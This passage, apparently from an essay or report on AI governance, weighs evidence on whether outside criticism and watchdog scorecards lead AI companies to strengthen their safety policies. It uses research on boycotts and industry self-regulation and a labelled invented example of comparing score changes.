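Stelling and colleagues write that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. The works they cite support this claim only weakly. Two are about how a good social record attracts staff, one is about naming and shaming, and one, evidently cited by mistake, is about contraceptive use among Nigerian adolescents. Older research on boycotts and pollution is more helpful.

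Brayden King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) examines boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott attracted more press coverage or when their sales or reputation had already declined. OpenAI's retreat over exit agreements fits this pattern, since it came during a week of bad publicity about departing safety researchers.

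The comparison with AI is imperfect. A shopper can usually switch clothing brands easily, but a business that has built its software around Claude would find switching harder. A customer who leaves Anthropic over a weakened safety policy may also end up with a company whose policy is no better. King's research also relies on boycotts that newspapers covered, and those were probably larger and better organized than most.

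*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), examined a program closer to an AI safety framework. The American chemical industry's trade association required its members to join Responsible Care, a program of environmental and safety codes, but had no explicit sanctions for members that ignored the codes. King and Lenox compared members' pollution with that of other chemical companies and found that members did not improve faster. There was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

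This result is a warning about voluntary AI policies, which usually lack sanctions too. But a careless chemical company could hide among many others and benefit from the program's good name, whereas the few leading AI companies each publish their own policy, so critics can more easily identify one that breaks its commitments. However, federal law required chemical plants to report their toxic releases whether or not they belonged to the program, and researchers have no comparable measure of the catastrophic risk each AI company creates.

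In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when companies keep their commitments to regulate themselves, using American industrial facilities that were subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if government inspectors closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to do so.

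For AI, this suggests that regular inspection may matter more than the size of a fine. Evaluators inside the companies are the closest equivalent to inspectors, but they are there by agreement and lack a regulator's powers. An air-pollution inspector also knows roughly what to measure, while AI companies and their critics still disagree about when a model has crossed a threshold.

### What to compare when a score rises

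Suppose that in March a watchdog criticizes Company A for letting too few outsiders test its models, and by July the company's score for outside testing has risen by 30 points. To help judge whether the criticism caused the increase, an auditor with full access also measures the company's security, which neither the watchdog nor the scorecard covers, and measures outside testing and security at similar companies that nobody criticized. All the numbers are invented.

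| | Rise in outside testing | Rise in security |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 30 | 10 |
| Similar companies, on average | 12 | 9 |
| Difference | 18 | 1 |

The other companies' testing scores also rose, by 12 points, so a new law, customer demand or more generous scoring could explain that much of Company A's rise. General improvement at Company A, perhaps under a better head of safety, explains little of the remaining 18 points, because its security score rose only 1 point more than its rivals' did. That leaves about 17 points that could be a response to the criticism.

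Company A's internal documents, which outsiders almost never see, could still overturn this conclusion. If a memo from January shows that the company had already budgeted for the extra testing, the watchdog did not cause the change, although it may have brought it forward. A memo from April that discusses the report would be strong evidence that the watchdog did cause the change.

Critics also tend to choose companies that are doing unusually badly, and some of those would have recovered anyway, so the comparison companies should have started with similarly low scores. Rivals may also read the report and increase their own testing to avoid being criticized next. If so, the criticism caused some of their 12-point increase, and the estimate of 17 is too low.

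With so few AI companies, the average may mislead. If three rivals' scores rose by 0, 6 and 30 points, the average rise would also be 12, but Company A's rise would not be unusual, because one rival's score rose just as much without any criticism.

It is hard to tell whether outside criticism caused Meta's rise in the AI Safety Index. More generous grading is an unlikely explanation, since the other companies' scores fell. But the institute that publishes the index had criticized all the companies, so there is no uncriticized company to compare with Meta. Nobody outside Meta knows when it planned the changes to its framework, and the legal deadlines came at about the same time.

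### Criticism and changes that outsiders never see

Even a careful comparison can use only public criticism and public changes. Many critics approach a company privately first, as Habryka did with his complaint about Anthropic's security. If the company fixes the problem, the critic may have no reason to publish.

Counting only public complaints can understate how often critics succeed, because public disputes are disproportionately ones that a company has already decided not to settle. Suppose ten people complain privately and the company satisfies four of them. The other six publish their complaints, and the company then satisfies one. A count of public complaints would show a success rate of one in six, although half of the critics succeeded.

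Companies also choose whom to credit. They are more willing to thank readers for clarifications, as Anthropic did with version 3.1, than for costly changes, and they may credit critics for changes they had already decided to make. A study that counted only acknowledged changes would overstate critics' influence on wording and probably understate their influence on costly changes.

Such a count leaves out deterrence. A company might consider five ways to weaken its framework, drop two because it expects an outcry, and publish the other three. Outsiders would see the three weakenings but wouldn't know that the prospect of criticism had prevented two more. A company that fears criticism more will publish fewer bad proposals, so critics will have fewer successes to point to.

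Evaluators who work inside the companies could keep dated records of proposed revisions, including any that a company abandons. They could publish how many proposals were abandoned and, in general terms, why, without revealing details. But employees who knew that an evaluator was keeping count might stop putting such proposals in writing.
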